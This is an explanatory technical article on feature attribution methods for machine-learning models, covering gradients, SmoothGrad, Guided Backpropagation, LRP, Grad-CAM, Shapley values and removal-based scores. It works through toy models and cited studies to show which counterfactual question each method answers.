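# Feature attributions and the counterfactual questions they answer

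## What does a feature attribution claim about a model?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining one output of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input with many parts, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the columns of a loan application, and returns a prediction. A feature attribution gives each part a number, which people read as its importance to that prediction. Medical researchers often use these techniques. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists applications to intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and clinical trials. "Importance" has several meanings, and different methods measure different ones.

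Attribution treats a model as a function from features to a single number. A feature is whatever part of the input receives a score, such as a pixel, a patch of pixels, a column of a table, or a token (a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit). Most models return more than one number, so someone has to choose which one to explain. For example, an image classifier with a thousand classes computes a thousand logits, one raw score per class, and converts them into probabilities that sum to one. A feature's attribution score is the number that a given method assigns to it for the chosen output on a particular input. For images, the scores are usually drawn as a saliency map, or heatmap, which is bright where they are high.

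Every score rests on a comparison between what the model did and what it would have done if something had been different. A counterfactual question is about the model's output under a stated change to the input or the computation, such as "Would the model still have refused this applicant with a higher credit score?" Questions about a feature's absence are harder to pose, because an image network has no input value that means "no pixel here". They need a removal, a procedure that stands in for absence, such as replacing the feature with zero, an average, or a value from another example. The input that supplies the comparison is the reference, which much of the literature calls the baseline. It may be a single input, such as an all-black image, or a distribution of inputs, such as the training data.

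The main methods appeared within about five years. In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues drew the gradient of a class's output with respect to every pixel as a picture, in which bright pixels were those where a tiny change would move the output most. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion, covering part of the image with a grey square and recording how far the prediction fell. LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, switches off many random subsets of features, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses its coefficients as scores. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP scores a feature by the average change in the output when that feature is added, over all orders in which the features can be added one at a time. The same year Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated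 Gradients, which adds up gradients along the straight line from the reference to the input. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have since applied the same few techniques to training examples and to the internal parts of networks.

### Four readings of one heatmap

Suppose a network looks at chest X-rays and returns a logit for pneumonia, and the heatmap for one patient lights up over a watermark in the corner of the film. A radiologist concludes that the watermark was important to the diagnosis. That could mean any of the following:

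- If the watermark were slightly fainter, the output would shift.
- If the watermark were gone, the output would fall.
- The watermark supplied a share of the output, say 2 of the 3 units by which the logit exceeds its value on a blank reference image.
- The watermark carries information about who has pneumonia, perhaps because one hospital stamps its films and also treats the sickest patients.

One of these claims can easily be true while another is false. The network's response to the watermark may be all-or-nothing, so that fading it slightly does nothing but erasing it changes the output a lot. Or the film may also carry a metal marker from the same hospital, and either mark may be enough for the network to predict pneumonia. Erasing only the watermark then leaves the output unchanged, although a method that divides the output into shares could still attribute half of it to the watermark.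 The claim about information concerns patients and hospitals rather than the network, so it could be true even if the watermark has no effect on the network's output.

The picture alone doesn't show which kind of score it displays. A gradient has units of output per unit of brightness, while the effect of a removal and a share both have units of output. When software converts the numbers to colours, the units are lost, and often the signs as well. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field's mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report finding the resulting confusions in published applied work. These include the beliefs that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that a higher score marks a feature as more important for the underlying phenomenon. Neither belief follows from any standard method without strong further assumptions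 about how the data were generated.

A study of lung-cancer trials shows how one reading of an attribution can be mistaken for another. Drug trials admit only patients who meet a list of eligibility criteria, many of them limits on laboratory values. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), eight in ten patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer did not qualify. To find out which criteria the trials could do without, Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues used the records of 61,094 patients to emulate completed trials under different sets of criteria (*Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, 2021). The output was the hazard ratio for survival, roughly the death rate among treated patients relative to the comparison group, so a lower figure favours the drug. The features were the criteria, each either in force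 or not. The score was the Shapley value, which *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes as the average effect on the hazard ratio of adding one criterion, across all combinations of the others.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote Liu's team as concluding that criteria with Shapley values close to zero "had no effect on the hazard ratio of the overall survival". This does not follow, because a Shapley value is an average, and contributions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose a trial has only two possible criteria, one on platelet counts and one on age, and the platelet criterion raises the hazard ratio by 0.05 on its own but lowers it by 0.05 when the age criterion is also in force. Its Shapley value is zero, yet dropping it changes the ratio by 0.05 with or without the age criterion. Liu's team wanted to know what would happen if a criterion were removed,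 but they relied on its share of the total effect. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, one cannot in general answer such questions from scores of this type.

The study's practical advice has better support than its claim about single criteria. With looser criteria chosen from the data, an average trial could admit more than twice as many people, and its hazard ratio was about 0.05 lower. This result compares two lists of criteria, so it holds even if one doubts the Shapley values.

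### The output is part of the question

The pneumonia network had one obvious number to explain. Most models have several, and a feature's importance can depend on which one we choose, even when the model and the removal stay the same. Suppose an animal classifier returns logits of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for car, and covering a patch of fur changes them to 3, 1 and 0. The cat logit falls by 2, so the fur matters a great deal to that number. The probability of cat falls only from 0.88 to 0.84, so the fur hardly matters to it. The margin of cat over dog stays at 2, so the fur doesn't matter at all to the choice between those two animals.

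The gap arises because the softmax converts logits to probabilities. It sets the probability of class i to exp(f_i) divided by the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes j, where f_i is the logit of class i. Adding any function of the input, g(x), to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because exp(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this addition changes the gradient of each logit by the gradient of g, so two networks can give identical probabilities on every input but have very different logit heatmaps. They conclude that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) describes the same problem for a single feature. The gradient of the class probability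 can be zero, as if the feature had no impact, while the gradient of the logit can take any value.

In practice, logit maps do better than this argument would suggest. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient-based methods give considerably different results for the two outputs, and that explaining the logit gives stronger localization. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesize that logit gradients look sensible because a logit can be treated as an unnormalised log-density, a measure of how typical the input is of its class, and ordinary training may happen to bring that density close to the real one. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the gradient maps improved when the two densities were brought closer together and degraded when they were moved apart. If they are right, a bright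 pixel in such a map may reflect what cats generally look like more than what led the network to score cat above dog.

To find those grounds, one can explain the difference between the two logits. The added function g cancels in this difference too, and the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so networks with the same probabilities get the same answer. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) uses this difference as the output, but attributes it to concepts extracted from the network rather than to input features.

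An explanation of a language model's prediction often depends more on the alternative it is compared with than on the predicted word itself. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) uses the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continues with "barking". If the question is only why the model predicted "barking", a common gradient method usually gives the highest score to the last token of the prompt, "from". That token may well matter most, but "crying" and "walking" would fit after it just as well. Explaining why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying" requires a separate set of scores, as does explaining why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking". Similarly, *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) examines a speech translation system that has to translate the English word "curious" as either "curiosa" or "curioso" in Italian.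 One saliency map over the audio explains why the system produced the word, and another explains why it chose the feminine form.

If the saliency maps for two classes highlight the same pixels, a reader cannot learn from them why an image classifier ranked one class above the other. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, took the two classes that a network ranked highest for an image, made a saliency map for each, and measured how far the brightest 5% of pixels overlapped. They tested five methods related to Grad-CAM, which draws coarse heatmaps from a network's late convolutional layers, on four architectures and two sets of photographs. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below one half. Most methods failed, even where the two classes were largely unrelated. Williamson and colleagues count this against the methods, but some of the overlap may be accurate, because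 each map explains one class's logit and not the difference between two. If fur raises both the cat logit and the dog logit, accurate maps of the two logits will both highlight the fur.

### Assumptions, and two toy models

Sarpong and Commey make these difficulties the thesis of their survey: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They trace the differences between methods to five choices: what a feature's absence means, what the method compares the input with, which path it follows between the two, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity must stay constant when a method passes credit backward through a network's layers. They also want authors who publish attributions to fill in a ten-item checklist. Its first item covers the model and the output, although the output is not one of the five choices.

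The model x1·x2 outputs 1 at the input (1,1). With (0,0) as the reference, both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each feature one half, as symmetry would suggest. With (1,0) as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives the first feature 0 and the second 1, because only the second differs between reference and input. Both results are correct. The first divides the change in output from (0,0) to (1,1), and the second divides the change from (1,0) to (1,1), though both changes happen to equal 1.

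Occlusion, single-reference Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the same attributions on a linear model if they share a reference. If they then disagree on another model, that model must have some curvature or some interaction between features, though the disagreement does not show which features are involved or how. Sarpong and Commey therefore go a little too far when they infer that a disagreement between methods that make different choices reflects those choices and not the model.

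Two toy models, each with two features, are enough to make the main methods diverge. Model A is min(1, x1 + x2): it adds the features and caps the result at 1. Model B is x1·x2², a lopsided relative of the survey's example. For both, the input to explain is (1,1) and the reference is (0,0). Their outputs at the four corners, where each feature has either its actual value or its reference value, are:

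| x1, x2 | Model A: min(1, x1 + x2) | Model B: x1·x2² |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

In model A, either feature is enough on its own, as when an email contains two suspicious words and a spam filter would flag it for either one. Model B requires both features. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, the table shows the effect of every possible removal in both models.

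It leaves out what happens between the corners. Model A reaches its cap when the features sum to 1 and stays flat beyond that, so the input (1,1) lies well inside the flat part. In model B, squaring x2 makes no difference at the corners, since 0 and 1 are their own squares. But starting from (1,1), halving x1 lowers the output to 0.5, while halving x2 lowers it to 0.25. Some methods give x2 extra credit for this larger drop, but methods that evaluate the model only at the corners cannot.

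## What do gradients and relevance propagation tell us about an input?

The gradient score of a feature x_i is ∂f/∂x_i, the rate at which the output f changes when that feature changes and all others stay fixed. It answers the counterfactual question of how fast the output would rise or fall if, for example, a pixel were infinitesimally brighter. Computing gradients takes little compute because backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates derivatives when a network is trained, finds the slope for every pixel in a single pass. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan et al., 2013) showed that the resulting maps could be used to initialize an object-segmentation program.

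### From a slope to a larger change

People usually want to know what would happen if a feature disappeared or changed a lot, and rarely care about infinitesimal changes. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026), the gradient is a useful proxy for the effect of a large change only if the model is roughly linear over the whole change, or robust to changes that make the input unlike real data. Ordinary training doesn't encourage either property, and a user may have no way to check for them.

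For Model B, x1·x2², the gradient gives the exact effect of any change to x1 alone, but for x2 it is accurate only for small changes. The slopes are x2² for x1 and 2·x1·x2 for x2, so the gradient at (1,1) is (1,2). With x2 fixed, the model is linear in x1, so setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, which matches the slope. Lowering x2 by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.0199, close to the 0.02 implied by the slope. Lowering x2 to 0 lowers the output by only 1, although the slope implies 2.

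On model A, min(1, x1 + x2), the gradient at (1,1) is (0,0) because the function is flat there, a condition known as saturation. These zeros are correct even for large decreases in one feature, since the other alone keeps the output at 1. They are incorrect when both features decrease and their sum drops below 1. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) describe how to create the same situation in an image network. They optimise two patches on a background of noise until either patch alone produces the same output as both, and they expect a good method to score the patches equally. Scores of zero for both would be equal, and correct about the effect of removing one patch, but would give neither patch any credit for the output.

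### Gradient times input

An input with a large gradient doesn't necessarily contribute much to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a forecast of capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second investment. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, $105,000 of the final capital comes from the first and only $10,000 from the second.

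Multiplying each slope by the feature's value gives these dollar amounts, a method called gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation to the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation treats the model as linear between the input and zero. On the toy models, it gives (0,0) for A and (1,2) for B. These are the same numbers as the gradient because both inputs equal 1, but they are in units of output. The scores for B sum to 3, while the output is 1.

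The excess arises because doubling both inputs of model B multiplies its output by 2³. If multiplying a function's inputs by any positive number c multiplies its output by cᵏ, then by Euler's theorem the slopes times the inputs sum to k times the output. The scores therefore sum to the output when k is 1, as in linear models without a constant term and networks of ReLUs without biases. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its total input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a bias is a constant added to that total. Completeness is the property that scores sum to the output on the input minus the output on the reference. Sarpong and Commey restrict it to linear models for this method, which is too narrow because it leaves out these ReLU networks.

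When a network's output saturates, the gradient is close to zero, and so is gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise 200-letter DNA sequences that contain both GATA and CAGATG. The negative examples contained only one of the two. In the sequence they show, gradient times input misses GATA. Their own method, DeepLIFT, picks out both patterns by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Gradient times input has an implicit reference of 0, so a pixel with the value 0 always scores 0, however much the network depends on its being dark.

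The linear reading fails more badly on some networks than on others. Ancona and colleagues compared the summed scores of randomly chosen features with the change in output when those features were set to zero. On a shallow network that judged film reviews, every method they tried, including gradient times input, gave equivalent results because the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception V3, a large image classifier, the gradient-based methods often got even the sign of the change wrong. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that the failure of the linear approximation may also explain why raw gradient maps look noisy.

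### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad is the best-known remedy for noisy gradients. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, takes the gradient on each copy and averages the results. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) gives two reasons for the method: a feature with a strong overall effect can have a tiny gradient at the input, and gradients can fluctuate from one point to the next.

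If the average keeps the signs of the slopes, it is exactly the gradient of a smoothed model, as Sarpong and Commey show. The smoothed model's output at any point is the original model's average output over noisy copies of that point. The average therefore still describes an infinitesimal change to the input, but for the smoothed model instead of the original. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each feature, about 8% of the noisy copies of (1,1) land below model A's cap, where the slope is 1, so SmoothGrad gives each feature 0.08 instead of 0. With a standard deviation of 1, each gets 0.24. Neither figure is more correct, so anyone who publishes such a map needs to report the noise level too.

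On model B, the smaller noise level gives (1.25, 2). The extra 0.25 for x1 comes from the model's curvature in x2, and the original gradient had no noise to remove. This gives some support to an objection from Seo and colleagues, reported in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient of the prediction function.

Some versions of SmoothGrad average the absolute values of the gradients instead of the signed values, so the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a pixel's slope is 3 on half of the noisy copies and −3 on the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 3. *SmoothGrad* (2017) evaluates its maps largely by their visual coherence, which doesn't show whether the signed or absolute average describes the network better.

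### Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation

Other methods clean up the map by changing backpropagation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) compares the rules that the plain gradient and two of these methods apply at each ReLU. The gradient passes the backward signal if the ReLU was active, meaning that its input was positive. Deconvolution passes the signal if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the ReLU was active. Guided Backpropagation requires both.

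| ReLU's input | Backward signal | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided Backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), designed Deconvolution to reveal which patterns in the input excite a given feature map, the grid of responses that one filter produces as it slides over an image. They used a different method, occlusion, to find out which parts of a scene mattered for its classification. Guided Backpropagation serves a similar purpose to Deconvolution. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant of it to show which pixels are evidence for features that raise the output. The variant is designed to leave out evidence from pixels that raise the output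 by suppressing features that lower it.

If the negative signal is left out, the scores may no longer reflect how the input affects the output. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) outputs 0 for every x. At x = 1, the gradient is correctly 1 − 1 = 0. Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative signal and keeps the positive one, so it gives x a score of 1, even though no change to x would affect the output. The score instead describes the effect of changing x in a different network, where only the excitatory connections carry the change.

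In image networks, this filtering leaves largely a copy of the picture. Nie and colleagues prove that in a network with one layer of random convolutional filters, a ReLU and a random output layer, Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the input image for every class if there are enough filters. Each filter is a random direction, and it is active on a patch of the image only if it points partly the same way as the patch. Averaging the active filters cancels their other components and leaves the direction of the patch. The method's second condition then keeps only the positive output weights, so the patches add up to the image. The true gradient includes both positive and negative weights, which cancel out and leave random noise.

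Small filters make it possible to recover the image with realistic numbers of units. In the experiments, 64 convolutional filters gave a better copy of the image than 70,000 hidden units in a fully connected network. Deconvolution produced only noise in the simple random network, but it also recovered the image once Nie and colleagues added max-pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each small window.

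A trained network reconstructs less of the image, because its filters discard some patches, such as those without edges. The part it does reconstruct hardly depends on the class. Using VGG-16, a standard image classifier, Nie and colleagues compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The gradient maps differed far more between classes than those from Guided Backpropagation or Deconvolution. When a tiny perturbation made the network label a panda as a busby (a fur hat), the gradient map changed markedly, while the other two maps barely changed.

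*When Explanations Lie* (2019) finds that many modified backward passes share this fault, and attributes it to convergence. If a rule keeps only positive quantities, each layer mixes the scores with positive weights, and the differences between classes shrink relative to the scores. Suppose the maps for two classes start as (1,0) and (0,1), and every layer replaces (a,b) with (2a+b, a+2b). After four layers they are (41,40) and (40,41), which are nearly identical. True gradients avoid this because their negative terms preserve the differences.

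Defenders of these methods have tried to reinterpret the maps. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the methods show the input information used in the decision and do not score the inputs, and it cites their success in detecting spurious correlations. This is plausible when a map reveals a watermark that the network's filters let through. But under this interpretation brightness no longer means importance, and a map that looks the same for every class can't explain why the network chose one of them. Tests that randomise a network's weights cast further doubt on the defence.

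### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, divides a network's output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share again, until it reaches the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues call these shares relevance and require their total to stay the same from layer to layer. Their basic rule divides a unit's relevance in proportion to each input's contribution to the unit, which is the input's value times the weight of the connection.

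Consider a network without biases that has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(3x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and the output 2h1 + h2. At (1,1) both hidden units equal 2, so the output is 6.

1. The output's relevance is 6. The unit h1 contributed 4 of it and h2 contributed 2, so those are their relevances.
2. The inputs contributed 3 and −1 to h1, for a total of 2. Its relevance of 4 therefore splits into 6 for x1 and −2 for x2.
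3. The inputs contributed 1 each to h2, so its relevance of 2 splits into 1 and 1.
4. Adding up gives 7 for x1 and −1 for x2, and the total is still 6.

The gradient of this network at (1,1) is also (7, −1), and so is gradient times input. Relevance matches gradient times input because of how the rule treats hidden units. A hidden unit's relevance is its activation times the slope of the output with respect to it. The rule then divides by the unit's total input, which equals the activation when the ReLU is active, so the two cancel and leave the product of input, weight and slope. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for ReLU networks in general, apart from a small constant, ε, that users add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

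If the network has biases, the equivalence still holds when the bias counts as one of the contributions in the denominator, but the features' scores no longer sum to the output because the biases receive part of it. Model A is an extreme case. Written as a ReLU network, it is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (1,1) its hidden unit is off, so the output of 1 comes entirely from the output bias and both features receive 0.

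For other activation functions, Ancona and colleagues show that the rule amounts to gradient times input, with each unit's slope replaced by its output divided by its input. For a ReLU or tanh unit, this ratio is the average slope between zero and the unit's actual input. For a sigmoid, whose output at zero is 0.5, the ratio is not an average slope and can become very large. At an input of 0.01 it is about 50, while the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25.

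Practitioners often mix several rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes heatmaps of tissue images computed with the basic rule, with its constant ε, in the classification layer and an "αβ-rule" in the convolutional layers. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, and its simplest version gives relevance only to positive contributions. In the hidden layer of the example above, that version sends all 4 units from h1 to x1, so the final scores are 5 and 1.

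It is hard to say which counterfactual question these scores answer. Khakzar and colleagues hold that LRP's notion of contribution rests on removal, but neither LRP rule matches the effects of removing both inputs in the example. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 5, and setting x2 to 0 raises it by 1. The basic rule matches the effect for x2 but not for x1, because h1 switches off as x1 falls to 0. The positive-only rule happens to match the effect for x1, but it gives x2 a positive score even though the output would be higher without x2.

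Bach and colleagues suggest comparing the input instead with a nearby one on which the classifier is undecided. They also describe a separate method that finds such an input and multiplies the slopes there by the differences from the actual input, but LRP itself doesn't compute one. They acknowledge that conserving relevance doesn't determine a unique set of scores or guarantee that the scores are meaningful, and they present LRP as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. Sarpong and Commey report that using different rules in different layers gives more faithful maps than using any single rule. That supports mixing rules in practice, but a reader still can't tell from it what change in the image a given score describes.

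### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses true gradients but stops at a late convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the class logit over all positions in each feature map, uses the average as that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values. The result, enlarged to the size of the image, is close to gradient times input for internal features. Averaging over positions first can lose information. For example, if a feature map has an activation of 1 at two positions, and the slopes there are 2 and −2, its weight is 0 and it adds nothing to the result. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own slope and would keep both. *When Explanations Lie* also cites work by Viering and colleagues, who altered Grad-CAM's maps arbitrarily with only slight changes to a network's architecture.

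### Gradients that can change without the predictions

True gradients can also be manipulated. Srinivas and Fleuret found that adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, which gives anyone who can alter the model full control over a single logit's gradient map. Suppose they set g(x) to h(x) minus the original cat logit, where h is a function of their choosing. The new cat logit is then h(x), and if h depends only on the top left corner of the image, the gradient map for "cat" is zero outside that corner.

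One reply is that the gradient is correct for the new logit, and the mistake is treating one logit as the decision. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed subtracting the average over all classes from the final layer's weights, so that anything common to all logits cancels, as it does in the difference between two logits.

Srinivas and Fleuret give another example that these remedies don't address. It concerns the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which depends only on the probabilities. Adding a ripple such as 0.001·sin(10,000x) changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. SmoothGrad offers some protection here, since noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spans many periods of the ripple and averages it away. Both constructions prove that misleading gradients are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them.

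The experiments by Srinivas and Fleuret are more relevant to ordinary networks. They replaced the pixels with the smallest gradients by the image's mean value and measured how much a standard classifier's accuracy fell. Gradients from a second network, trained with a penalty on large gradients, identified the unimportant pixels better than the classifier's own gradients did. The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly (76.6% against 78.0%). Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners either to avoid logit gradients or to use them only on networks that were trained with such a penalty or trained to model the distribution of the images. This advice has a drawback for anyone auditing an existing system, because a retrained network is no longer the one whose decisions need explaining.

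## What does it mean to remove a feature?

One can find out what a model would output without a feature by removing the feature and running the model again. This avoids the linear approximation behind gradients, but few models accept an input with a missing feature, so the score depends on what replaces the removed feature.

### Three choices behind a removal score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 published explanation methods all simulate the removal of features. The methods differ in three choices:

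- how they remove features;
- which behaviour of the model they explain, such as a single prediction or the error over a whole dataset;
- how they summarise the effects of removal in one result per feature.

A removal method extends the model f, which needs a value for every feature, to a function F(x, S), where S is the set of features that remain. F must use only the values of the features in S, and it must equal f when S contains every feature. Many functions meet both requirements, and f does not determine which to use. For model A, min(1, x1 + x2), the output without x2 could be min(1, x1), which treats x2 as 0, or min(1, x1 + 0.5), which treats it as 0.5.

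Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, a shorter version of the same work, classify the best-known methods as follows:

| Method | Removal | Behaviour explained | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | One prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| Permutation test | Values from other examples | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
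| LIME for images | A default value | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear model |
| LIME for tables | Draws from a replacement distribution | One prediction | Coefficients of a linear model |
| SHAP | Values drawn with or without regard to the remaining features | One prediction | Shapley value |

A permutation test shuffles the values in one column of a dataset and records how much the model's error rises. This measures the feature's effect on accuracy over the whole dataset and doesn't explain any one patient's prediction. Some versions of SHAP remove features in the same way, but use the result to explain individual predictions.

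Because the choices are independent, the framework can help explain why two methods give different results. PredDiff, for example, averages the output over plausible values of the missing feature but otherwise works like occlusion. If the two methods give different results for the same picture, the cause must be how they replace the missing feature. Covert and colleagues also combined the choices in new ways to get more than 60 further methods to compare.

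On the toy models, setting one feature at a time to 0 gives scores of (0,0) for model A, where either feature is enough, and (1,1) for model B, x1·x2², which needs both. Each score is exactly how much the output would fall if that feature were set to 0. The scores aren't shares of the output, since they sum to 0 for model A and 2 for model B, while both models output 1.

Some methods instead measure the effect of adding a single feature to an empty input. The scores are then (1,1) for model A and (0,0) for model B, the reverse of the scores for removal. In the spam-filter example, deleting either suspicious word changes nothing, but either word alone would be enough to get an otherwise harmless email marked as spam. LIME and SHAP avoid such all-or-nothing results by combining many removals of different sizes.

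### What to put in the gap

The replacement can change the scores even when everything else stays the same. Suppose that the values of both features in model B are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The effects of removing each feature at (1,1) are then:

| Replacement for the missing feature | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 1 |
| The mean, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Random draws, with the outputs averaged | 0.5 | 0.67 |

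The last two scores for x2 differ because the square of the average value is 0.25, while the average of the squares is 0.33. For Model A, both features score 0 in every row because when either is removed, the other keeps the output at its cap.

With images, the replacements differ in more than their numbers. Consider a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms, and suppose we want to know how much the dog's snout matters to a classifier. Each replacement poses a different question:

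- Black: would the output change if a black square covered the snout?
- Mean colour: would it change if the square had the average colour of the dataset?
- Blur: would it change if the snout lost its fine detail?
- Generated fill: would it change if the region held whatever an image generator considers likely there?
- Random draws: how would it change, on average, if the region came from other photographs?
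- Retraining: how well could a new network do if it never saw this region?

Black is popular because zero seems neutral. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, find no clear justification for this, particularly if the network adds constants to its inputs or if only part of the image is black. In some images, darkness is evidence. For example, low values in pressure recordings of the oesophagus can indicate a disease because they show that normal contractions are absent. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, point out that a reference of zeros may then match the disease instead of its absence.

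Blur removes too little. When Jain and colleagues blurred entire photographs, they could still roughly tell what the pictures showed, and a network may be able to as well. A low score under blur therefore means that fine detail didn't matter, but the object itself may still have mattered.

A generated fill looks more natural, but the generator may put another snout where the first one was, in which case the score reflects how this snout differs from a typical one. A region drawn at random from an unrelated photograph rarely fits its new surroundings. Researchers disagree about whether random draws should fit the features that remain, and the choice matters most when features are correlated.

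A score computed by retraining without a feature describes the data rather than the original model. Suppose that x1 and x2 are equal in every example that model B will ever receive. A new model that receives only x2 can output x2³ and match model B every time, so removing x1 doesn't make the predictions worse, even though model B multiplies by x1. A hospital can use such a score to decide whether to stop collecting a measurement, but not to learn whether its present model relies on that measurement.

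### Inputs the model has never seen

Covert and colleagues trace the logic of removal to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in all but one circumstance. Covering a snout with a black square breaks this condition because it adds a square as well as removing the snout. If the network's training data had no such squares, its output may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs. The score then combines the effect of losing the snout with the effect of an off-distribution input, and the two can't be separated using the score alone.

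Jain and colleagues measured how large the unwanted effect can be. They divided 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, increasingly labelled the results as mazes, crossword puzzles or cartons. Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to what the photograph showed. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first.

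"Crossword puzzle" is an understandable label for a picture covered in black squares, but the network appears to be responding to the pattern of the squares when it should be making its best guess from the rest of the picture. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias. They found much the same bias when they replaced the black with the mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blur reduced the bias but didn't remove it, perhaps because it leaves so much of the image in place.

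The bias also affects the scores. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the same network with eight replacement colours, from black and white to pure red, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. The rankings agreed hardly more than random rankings would. Blacking out the patches that LIME ranked highest also changed predictions about as often as blacking out random patches.

The scores still accurately describe how the network responds to coloured squares. But few users of LIME want to know this, and they don't expect the explanation to depend on a colour that the software chose.

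Some networks don't need a replacement for a removed feature. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each into a token that records its position, and processes the tokens as a set, so one can remove a patch by leaving out its token. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually kept its prediction when they did this, or changed it to something related. LIME's scores then can't depend on the choice of replacement colour. The transformer was also less biased than ResNet-50 when both received black squares, so the architecture accounts for part of the difference.

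Blacking out patches can still bias a transformer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". When they black out irrelevant patches, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Over many scans, the model's predictions shift systematically towards "healthy" as more patches are blacked out, even if the centre, where tumours are most likely, stays uncovered.

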